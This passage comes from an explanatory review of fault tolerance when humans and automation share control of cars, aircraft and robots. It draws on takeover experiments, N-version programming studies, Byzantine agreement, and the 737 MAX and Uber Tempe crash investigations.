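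Even drivers who notice the problem need time to regain control. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by Desmond and others in which people drove worse in the first 20 seconds after an automation failure than when they corrected for a gust of wind while driving manually. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. In another experiment they cite, by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers steered less erratically during those 20 seconds if they had chosen when to take over, a choice drivers rarely have when the machine fails.

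### Obstacles that only one of them could see

Bhardwaj and colleagues directly tested whether drivers and automation cover each other's faults. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles on the centreline. Each obstacle came into view 40 metres ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid it. On every run, the experimenters hid two obstacles from the driver by not drawing them on the screen, and another two from the automation by not sending it their positions. Both agents could detect the other six. No alarm signalled the faults.

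The participants drove three runs under each of three schemes:

- In Active Safety, the driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision.
- In Autopilot, the automation steered, and the driver could press a button on the wheel to take over.
- In Haptic Shared Control, both applied torque to the wheel throughout, and the driver's grip set the balance between them.

They also drove without automation, and the automation drove without them. The table gives the number of obstacles hit out of the number encountered.

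| Condition | Hidden from neither | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Driver alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | n/a | 66 of 330 (20%) |
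| Automation alone | 0 of 24 | n/a | 6 of 6 | 6 of 30 (20%) |

When driving alone, each agent hit every obstacle it could not detect, which was 20 per cent of the total. Together they avoided 367 of the 396 obstacles hidden from one of them, so under every scheme each agent covered most of the other's faults. But at least one agent detected each obstacle, so the redundancy calculation would predict no collisions. The other 29 obstacles were hit because the agent that had detected them did not get the vehicle round them.

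Most of these collisions, 19 of the 29, happened under Active Safety with obstacles hidden from the driver. The automation detected the obstacle and turned the wheel, but many drivers, who felt the wheel turn suddenly on a road that looked clear, would not let go. Under Autopilot, the automation was already steering, so the same drivers let it steer around the obstacle.

For obstacles hidden from the driver, Active Safety did significantly worse than both Autopilot (p = 0.001) and Haptic Shared Control (p = 0.0007). Over all obstacles, however, the scheme had no significant effect on hits (p = 0.398), because its effect depended on the type of fault (p = 0.036 for the interaction). The hits therefore don't establish that any scheme is the safest overall.

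Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Haptic Shared Control gave the best overall team performance, mainly because of how drivers passed the obstacles they avoided. Under Haptic Shared Control, vehicles strayed less from the centreline on average (2.48 metres, against 2.63 under Autopilot and 2.74 under Active Safety). They also began to swerve 0.86 metres earlier than under Autopilot, which is less than a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second. When the automation had missed an obstacle, drivers began to swerve 2.7 metres later under Autopilot than under Active Safety, where they were already steering. Even so, drivers under Autopilot hit only one of the 66 obstacles that the automation missed.

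The nine collisions with obstacles that both agents could detect are more worrying, because neither agent hit any such obstacle when driving alone. If sharing control made no difference, the chance that all nine would fall in the shared runs rather than the manual ones would be roughly 4 per cent, even treating every obstacle as an independent trial. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this comparison statistically, so the evidence that sharing caused these collisions is suggestive at best.

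If it did cause them, they matter more on real roads, where faults are much rarer than in the experiment. The driver in the redundancy calculation misses 10 hazards in 1,000 and hits all 10 when driving alone. At the experiment's rates, the same driver would have about 26 collisions under Autopilot and 18 under Active Safety, both worse than driving alone, and 5 under Haptic Shared Control. The figure for Haptic Shared Control depends almost entirely on a single collision in the experiment, and one more would have raised it to about 10, the same as for the driver alone. The experiment is therefore too small to settle whether sharing control helps when faults are rare.

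The study also provides little evidence about vigilance, because each run lasted only about 90 seconds and the experimenters had told participants how many obstacles each agent would miss. The simulator was simple, and nobody could brake. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that Active Safety might do much better if the automation could turn the road wheels without turning the steering wheel in the driver's hands.

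The automation also failed only by doing nothing. It never swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there, so drivers who felt an unexpected pull would always have been right to yield. On a real road, the machine could produce the same pull because it had detected a hidden pedestrian or because it had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A driver who always yielded would not correct the machine's false alarms, and one who always resisted would get no help with hidden hazards.

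### Failures without a warning

A failure is silent if the machine misses a hazard and does not ask the driver to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that silent failures are probably more common in today's partly automated cars than failures with a takeover request, although most research concerns the latter. The redundancy argument relies most on the driver in silent failures, because a machine that requests a takeover has at least detected that something is wrong.

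Earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues review found, as expected, that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often after silent failures of lane keeping. Drivers also braked later after silent failures than when they drove manually.

In their own simulator study, 48 drivers each met six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A display projected onto the view of the road showed one group coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second group the car's planned path, and a third group both. A fourth group saw neither. When the car missed a hazard, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased their trust most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved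 takeovers by raising drivers' awareness.

A display that draws boxes around the hazards the machine detects is a promising way to help drivers notice the ones it misses, because those hazards have no box. The driver still has to look at the road as well as the display to notice that a box is absent. Greater trust is a doubtful benefit, since drivers who trust the car more may check it less. To judge whether a display helps cover faults, it is better to measure drivers' awareness than their trust.

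George and colleagues compared haptic shared control with traded control. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a simulated rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour. In every automated trial, the automation failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered on a collision course, so the driver had to intervene. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. In the haptic version, the driver had to correct the automation while it continued to steer.

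The more the driver's and automation's torques conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They welcomed subtle guidance that matched their intentions and disliked having to fight the wheel. George and colleagues recommend making it effortless for drivers to intervene. That is sensible when the machine is at fault, but a motor that gives way to a light touch would also give way to drivers who are wrong, like those in Bhardwaj's experiment who held the wheel straight towards obstacles they could not see.

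George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, because the participants were few and similar. Another limitation, shared with most research on takeovers, is that failures are frequent. Participants met one in every automated trial, each about 100 seconds long, and had been warned that the system might cause collisions. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, a 2025 study of takeover requests, drivers had to take over nine times, each time 30 to 60 seconds after the automation began driving. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also used nine takeover scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks.

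Researchers need the machine to fail often to collect enough data in an afternoon, but participants who have just seen it fail have much less reason to rely on it than a driver whose car has steered faultlessly for a year. These experiments therefore probably underestimate how often drivers miss what the machine misses, and none of them provides a figure to replace the invented 30 per cent.

### Transferring control before it is too late

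Since people need time to take over, a machine could involve them before it reaches its limits. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose this for severe anomalies in flight, such as damage to a control surface. Current autopilots disengage once they can no longer cope, which may give the pilot control at the worst possible moment. Eraslan and colleagues instead monitor how much of each actuator's range is still available:

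c = 1 − |u|/u_max

Here u is the actuator's current deflection and u_max its limit. If an elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, can move 25 degrees and is already at 20, it has 1 − 20/25 = 0.2 of its capacity left. When the remaining capacity is 0, the elevator cannot push the nose any further in that direction, whether the human or the machine is flying. Remaining capacity therefore directly measures whether a pilot's share is still feasible.

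In the first architecture, the pilot takes over when remaining capacity starts to change abnormally fast, roughly three standard deviations from its usual rate of change. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tested this with a joystick and a laptop. Partway through, the simulated aircraft suddenly became harder to control. A sound, their signal to take over, played either immediately, 1.1 seconds later (when the capacity rule would trigger), or 5.5 seconds later.

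The autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478. With the human taking over, the error was 354 for the immediate alert, 348 for the capacity-based alert and 383 for the late one. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. The capacity-based alert gave a smoother transfer, since the error rose by 26 from the ten seconds before the anomaly to the ten seconds after it, compared with 82 for the immediate alert and 216 for the late one. With a milder anomaly and only three participants, the capacity-based alert had no clear advantage.

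Eraslan and colleagues theorize that pilots perceive the change in capacity themselves. In the experiment, however, a sound alerted them, and they responded in about a second. The results are therefore evidence about when to alert a pilot who is ready to act, but not about whether a pilot would notice the anomaly without an alert.

In the second architecture, the autopilot flies throughout and the pilot supervises it. The pilot chooses a number μ that determines how far the autopilot holds back from the actuator's limits. Once the autopilot requests more than a threshold b, the system reduces the request u to

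(u + μb)/(1 + μ)

If b is 75 per cent of the limit and the autopilot requests 100 per cent, μ = 1 gives 87.5 per cent and μ = 9 gives 77.5 per cent. A higher μ keeps more capacity in reserve for the next anomaly, but the aircraft follows its commanded course less closely. The pilot can also give the autopilot an estimate of how badly the actuators are damaged.

Ten people used this scheme to deal with two successive anomalies in a simulated F-16 fighter. The aircraft followed its course better and kept more capacity than under any of three autopilots without human input. But the participants had learned suitable values of μ in training, and coloured lines on the screen showed how severe each anomaly was. The software also supplied the damage estimate for them, with a built-in error. The experiment shows that the extra inputs help the autopilot, but it is weak evidence that pilots could work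 out those inputs during a real emergency.

Authority can also move gradually. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that predicts its path half a second ahead and estimates the risk of leaving the safe area or hitting another vehicle. As the risk rises, the system lowers a cap α on the automation's authority. If a fault reverses the automation's intended steering command or makes it much larger, the system replaces the faulty command with α times the intended one. If the automation intended 4 degrees and α is 0.5, it contributes 2 degrees and the driver has to supply the other 2.

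In simulations, the car stayed in its lane even as a fault gradually added about 17 degrees to the steering command. The simulated driver was a formula whose form Huang and colleagues fitted to five people changing lanes. They then set it to supply exactly the missing steering, with a lag of 0.2 seconds, which assumes that the driver always notices and responds correctly. If the driver were looking at a phone, the same scheme would reduce the machine's steering with nobody to replace it.

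The scheme also depends on comparing the automation's intended command with its actual command. This works if the steering actuator is faulty but the software's command is right. If the camera has missed a motorcyclist, however, the intended command is itself wrong and the actual command matches it, so the comparison gives no reason to limit it. The risk estimate doesn't help if it uses the same camera.

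*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) presents a method that does not depend on a timely human response. The remote pilot's commands to an unmanned aircraft may arrive up to ten seconds late. For each position of an approaching aircraft, the onboard system calculates in advance how long it can safely wait for the pilot before it takes evasive action itself. In 10,000 simulated encounters, waiting caused no near mid-air collisions, and the aircraft made about 16 per cent more use of the pilot's commands than a system without this feature. The machine can cover for the pilot's delay only if it has detected the other aircraft, so the method does not protect against the machine's own silent failures.

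### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when a safety analysis relies on people to cover a machine's fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, examined that analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report on pilot response. The report concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions.

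MCAS operated while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

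Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classed this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In doing so, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions. A hazard's class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing's assumptions about pilots influenced how strict the requirements for MCAS were.

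Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the nose drop and felt the control column grow heavier. But the test didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the same sensor fault also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to find the right procedure amid these warnings.

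Three crews faced this combination. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and completed the flight. On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

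Flight data suggest that the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 did use the cutout switches, but the nose was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the data are consistent with the motor being reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The faulty sensor was a common cause, since it triggered MCAS and also made it harder for the pilots to respond. Boeing tested how pilots respond when the stabilizer moves, but should have tested how they respond when a failed sensor causes the movement. This is the same error as using the driver's general miss rate in the redundancy calculation. On the three flights, trained crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to show how often crews would fail in this situation, and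 the NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' own actions.

The report made seven recommendations to the FAA. When manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a fault, they should consider every alert the fault could produce, on the 737 MAX and on other airliners. The FAA should develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, a gap that a joint FAA and industry study identified in 2002. It should also require aircraft systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

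Better alerts and training make it more feasible for pilots to do their part, but they don't make the aircraft safe when pilots still respond unexpectedly. The report therefore also recommended design changes, where needed, to limit the harm from such responses, and of these measures only the design changes aim at fault tolerance.

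## Why components with different owners make faults harder to tolerate

Boeing designed MCAS and also wrote the safety analysis that relied on pilots, so its engineers could have traced what a failed sensor would do. Many shared control systems have no single designer. A car's steering motor, camera software and emergency braking may come from three companies, while a fourth sells the car.

Components with different owners may also differ in design. These two difficulties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A single company can commission two designs for the same job, usually so that one mistake doesn't disable both, and two rival companies can buy the same camera software and share its faults. Differences in design affect whether components fail together and whether anyone can tell which has failed, while separate ownership affects who can find this out and correct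 it.

### Do different designs fail differently?

An identical spare protects against wear, because if one steering motor burns out, the other will probably still work. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, but that this assumption does not carry over directly to software. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write N programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and another program, the voter, passes on the majority's output.

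If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²).

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson checked its output against that of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

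The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

A program that rarely fails can still be a poor backup if it fails on the same inputs as the program it backs up. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on the same 323. The California program would have looked like an excellent backup because it failed on fewer than 1 test in 1,000 overall. At that rate, chance alone would probably not have made it fail on any of the 323.

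The programmers had independently made similar mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Similarly, low sun makes it harder for both a driver and a camera to see.

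Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their argument that the students had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A NASA-led replication is a more persuasive answer. The team, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

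The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

A stronger objection is that if three programs fail in three different ways, there is no majority, so the voter does not pass on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson respond that a program that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. Which side is right depends on whether the system can safely do without an answer. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and if they disagree by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Swedish railway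 signals with two programs turn red when the programs disagree. A car at motorway speed cannot stop so easily, and handing control to the driver brings back the problems of a sudden takeover.

Using different designs still reduced failures in the experiment. According to the figures in the reply, an average program failed on 0.0007 of the tests and an average group of three on 0.00004, which is about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, of the tests, so their actual failure rate was about 27 times higher than predicted. Engineers can reasonably claim some benefit from diversity in a safety case, but they should not multiply the failure rates. Knight and Leveson also caution that their result comes from one fairly small program and may not extend to others.

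Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high levels of reliability the most critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. A billion hours of testing would take a single test rig about 114,000 years.

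Cost once limited how often people wrote multiple versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions written from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they may contain the same mistakes, so anyone who relies on them should test for coincident failures too.

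### When two sound controllers disagree

Voting also relies on correct components giving the same answer, but even rounding can make their answers differ. In an earlier experiment with the radar problem, correct programs did their calculations in different orders and got slightly different numbers, which made some of them look faulty. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers the same limited-precision function for comparing numbers.

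A tolerance of this kind works if all the right answers are close together, but the safe routes around the crate in the middle of the road are far apart. Suppose one working controller proposes passing 2 metres to its left (−2) and another 2 metres to its right (+2), while a third has failed to detect the crate and proposes driving straight ahead (0). A tolerance wide enough to accept both safe routes, which are 4 metres apart, also accepts the faulty one, which is 2 metres from either. With a tolerance of 1 metre, the voter can detect that all three disagree but not which is at fault. Taking the middle value can be sensible for three altimeters, but here that value is 0, which sends the car into the crate.

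The designers could check each route against a safety condition, such as staying at least 1.5 metres from the crate's centre, instead of comparing the routes with each other. Only the two sound routes would pass. However, the checker must know where the crate is, so it needs a sensor that can detect what the faulty controller missed. Another option is to compare what the controllers have detected, because there is only one right answer to whether a crate is there. The suppliers would then have to reveal what their controllers detect, which they may regard as a trade secret.

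### How many parties agreement requires

Comparison is even harder if a faulty component can give different information to different parties, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that if messages are unsigned, parties can be sure of reaching agreement despite f such faults only if there are at least 3f + 1 parties in total. It therefore takes at least four parties to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two.

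Suppose a remote operator directs two robots carrying a long beam, and radios each of them which side of a pillar to pass. The robots must choose the same side, or the beam will hit the pillar, so they tell each other what they heard. Robot A heard "left", but robot B reports "right". Either the operator sent contradictory orders or robot B is misreporting its order, and robot A cannot tell which. If robot B is at fault, A should obey the operator, and since A cannot rule that out, it goes left. But if the operator is at fault, robot B follows its own order for the same reason and goes right, and the beam hits the pillar.

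Adding a third robot, for four parties in all, solves the problem. Each robot follows the majority among its own order and the other two robots' reports. If the operator sends "left", "left" and "right", all three robots have the same three pieces of information and go left. If the operator is consistent and one robot misreports, each of the other two still follows the correct order, because its own order and the one true report outnumber the false one.

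The proof assumes that any party may behave arbitrarily and misreport what another party said. The bound is sufficient as well as necessary only if every party can reach every other directly, messages arrive within a known time, and the receiver knows who sent them. Unforgeable signatures change the result, because robots A and B could then show each other their signed orders, discover that the operator had contradicted himself, and both follow a default such as stopping.

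One human and two machines can tolerate a fault in some cases. If components fail only by falling silent, they do not spread contradictory information, and three parties can reach agreement. A shared steering wheel also prevents some contradictions, because a faulty motor cannot turn it left for the driver and right for another controller. When sound components should give identical outputs, a reliable voter can outvote one faulty component among three, because majority voting needs only 2f + 1 components to tolerate f faults.

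A system with a fourth party can still be unsafe. Agreement ensures that the non-faulty robots pass the pillar on the same side, but a worker may be standing there. If a common cause affects two of the four parties, there are more faults than the system can tolerate. A human would also have to exchange messages with the other parties. An operator planning a robot's route might have time for this, but a driver about to crash would not.

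### What separate ownership adds

Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, is particularly concerned about cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, whose parts keep their own goals and management. In one of his examples, four cranes together lift a load too heavy for any one of them. He counts the cranes as an ordinary system if a prime contractor or similar body can control their design and life cycles wherever safety depends on them. If their owners are too independent, the cranes may behave inconsistently while holding the same load.

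A component's internal state can be hidden from the rest of the system. In the gust example, the driver and motor each had to supply 2 newton-metres. Suppose the motor overheats and its supplier's software limits it to 1, but the only status it sends to the rest of the car is still "active". The motor can no longer supply its share, and nobody can tell until the car drifts. Suppliers may have commercial reasons for revealing so little, and owners whose components negotiate with each other may also want to keep their preferences private.

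Unstated assumptions at the interface between components cause other problems. A company writing braking software might assume that the brakes reach full force within 0.2 seconds, when their manufacturer designed them to take 0.5. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 9 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. Each component passes its own tests, and the problem appears only when they work together. Assume-guarantee contracts are one remedy, because they require each company to write such conditions down.

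Two functions may also command one actuator. Suppose an emergency braking function requests a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, while a driving computer that has not detected the hazard requests none. If each sends its request 50 times a second and the brakes follow the latest one, the target changes 100 times a second, and the car may brake much less than the emergency function requested. Always following the request for harder braking would prevent this, but then a false alarm from any component could stop the car in front of a lorry. Steering has no obvious equivalent rule, because neither left nor right is safer in general. Someone has to choose a rule for the whole car, and the supplier of one function cannot impose it on the supplier of the other.

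Separate software updates can change a component after the others have adapted to it. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes a similar problem with subsystems that learn. When a higher-level controller requests an action and the changed subsystem responds unexpectedly, confusion is likely as both try to correct the situation. Ordinary updates could have the same effect. In the earlier steering model, a driver with a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree held the wheel at −5 degrees against the motor. If an update doubles the motor's stiffness to 0.2, the same grip holds the wheel at only −2.5 degrees. The motor's supplier may have tested the update thoroughly, but not with every version of every other component. Five components with four versions each can form 1,024 combinations (4⁵).

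Faults can persist when the companies that own the components don't share their logs. Suppose a lane-keeping motor occasionally tugs the wheel for no apparent reason. The motor company's log shows that the motor correctly followed a lane position that had jumped by a metre. The camera company's log contains the image that caused the jump, but no sign that the car did anything unusual. Unless they share their logs, the companies may not discover the fault until the motor tugs while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The logs also need synchronised clocks, because an error of half a second can reverse the apparent order of the driver's pull and the motor's.

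Someone with authority over the whole system could demand the missing information, choose the braking rule and order joint tests. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* proposes a hierarchy with a human leader at the top. Each human or machine below reports to one superior, acts only within stated limits, and refers anything outside those limits to that superior. An inquiry must be able to trace every action to an identifiable person or role. The paper also reports that the English and Scottish law commissions want data from automated vehicles to be available to accident inquiries. The hierarchy would help once the owners had agreed who was in charge, but independent companies may not agree, or may each assume that another company has checked the whole system.

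### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system that Uber had added to the car was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why Volvo's emergency braking, Uber's system and the operator all failed to prevent the collision.

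Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic braking that could detect pedestrians. These features worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had made it possible for Uber to set up the car this way. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system had priority if both commanded it to brake.

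These were legitimate reasons not to run the two systems together unchanged. But Uber did not fully replace the protection it had switched off. Its own system braked at no more than 7 metres per second squared, although police calculated that the car could manage about 9 on that road. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact.

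The table combines the recorded events with the times at which Volvo's systems would have acted, according to a simulation by Volvo.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Its classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 2.5 | *Volvo's warning would have sounded* |
| 1.4 | *Volvo's automatic braking would have started* |
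| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises the emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Whenever Uber's system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The one-second suppression was meant to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Hidden internal state was therefore a problem even within the part of the car that Uber had designed itself.

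The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. A few months before the collision, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings.

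In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 miles an hour to below 10 in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Together, the simulation and the track test are good evidence, though not proof, that the disabled system could have saved the woman's life. The disabled functions had left no records of their own for investigators to examine.

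In effect, Uber had assigned emergencies to the operator, with no backup if she failed to respond, even though people supervising automation are well known to lose attention. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

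Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking active. It had changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority in which circumstances. The two companies could therefore solve the incompatibility by working together. But separate ownership explains only part of the crash. Uber alone had chosen the braking limits, the one-second delay and the single operator, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time of the crash.

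### Giving authority to whoever has better information

A priority rule that depends on circumstances needs a way to judge them. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a method for sites where a central control system directs autonomous vehicles from several manufacturers. The vehicles share the site with conveyors, handling stations and manually operated machines. The central system has information about the whole site, but some of it may be out of date. Each vehicle has current information about its immediate surroundings.

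Under their framework, authority over an interaction goes to whichever of the two has better information about the equipment the vehicle is approaching. Which one does depends on how much the equipment reports about its state, and on how recent and consistent the central system's information is.

| Central system's information | Equipment reports in detail | Equipment reports little |
|---|---|---|
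| Recent and consistent | Central system decides | Vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
| Old or inconsistent | Vehicle relies on its own sensors and alerts the central system | Vehicle stops and waits for clearance |

Markaj and colleagues mostly equate detailed reporting with a high level of automation, but they classify highly automated machines as hard to observe if the manufacturers reveal little about the machines' state.

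In operation, authority passes to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance of the equipment, when its sensor readings differ from the central system's information by more than a set amount, or when that information is older than a set limit. The vehicle also takes authority if the equipment is manual or only partly automated. Authority returns to the central system when the interaction ends or the vehicle detects a deadlock, in which nothing can proceed. The receiving party must acknowledge each transfer so that neither waits for the other to act.

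The framework also classifies deadlocks by who had authority at the time. If nobody had it, the vehicle should stop and ask for help. If authority was being transferred, the acknowledgement should determine who has it. If the parties acted on conflicting information, they have to reconcile it, and the vehicle's sensors take precedence close to the equipment.

The evidence is one simulated scenario. A central system sends two vehicles to the same transfer point, which it treats as ready, although the equipment is still moving into position and its interface doesn't report this. With fixed central authority, both vehicles commit and are deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the framework, the leading vehicle takes over at 7 seconds, when it comes close enough, and its sensors correct the central system's information. The central system then holds the other vehicle back, and both complete their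 transfers.

Markaj and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the scenario with messages in the format of VDA 5050, a standard interface between control systems and automated vehicles. This suggests that companies could add the framework to existing equipment without rewriting its control software. They also claim that the framework does not require manufacturers to agree on a common protocol. That claim needs some qualification, because the vehicles in the second demonstration reported their state and accepted commands to pause through a standard interface.

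They acknowledge that they set the distance, disagreement and age thresholds by hand and have not yet measured how well the framework performs in general. A more serious limitation for fault tolerance is that the vehicle's sensors were right in the only scenario they tested. A large disagreement between two sources shows only that at least one is wrong. If a dirty sensor had wrongly shown the transfer point as ready, the same rule would have let the vehicle replace correct central information with its own mistake.

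The software that assigns authority can also fail, although Markaj and colleagues assume that it is reliable. Some organisation has to own it, set its thresholds and persuade the manufacturers to let it pause their vehicles. That organisation is easy to identify on a site with a single operator, but on a public road, where each vehicle may have a different owner, there may be no one able to install the software.

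## Dividing a safety requirement by contract and by rule

When no organisation can direct every component while the system runs, the parties can agree beforehand on what each will do. They can write a contract for each component or adopt one rule for everybody, such as a minimum following distance. Other methods instead recompute each party's share of the safety requirement during operation.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

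An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes what a component can expect from its surroundings, and the guarantee G describes how the component must behave. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does, so the component may do anything once A fails. Engineers often make this explicit by replacing G with "G or not A", which gives the saturated form of the contract and accepts exactly the same components.

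The pair also provides a rule for assigning blame: a component is at fault if its assumptions held and its guarantee failed. In the braking example, the software's makers assumed that the brakes reach full force within 0.2 seconds, but the brakes take 0.5. If the software's contract includes that assumption, the software is not at fault when the car stops too late. The brake manufacturer is at fault only if it guaranteed 0.2 seconds. If it guaranteed 0.5, neither company broke its contract, but comparing the two contracts would have revealed the mismatch before the car was built.

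Engineers combine contracts by composition. For two saturated contracts, Graebener, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2021), in *Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System*, give the formula

G = G₁ and G₂
A = (A₁ and A₂) or not (G₁ and G₂)

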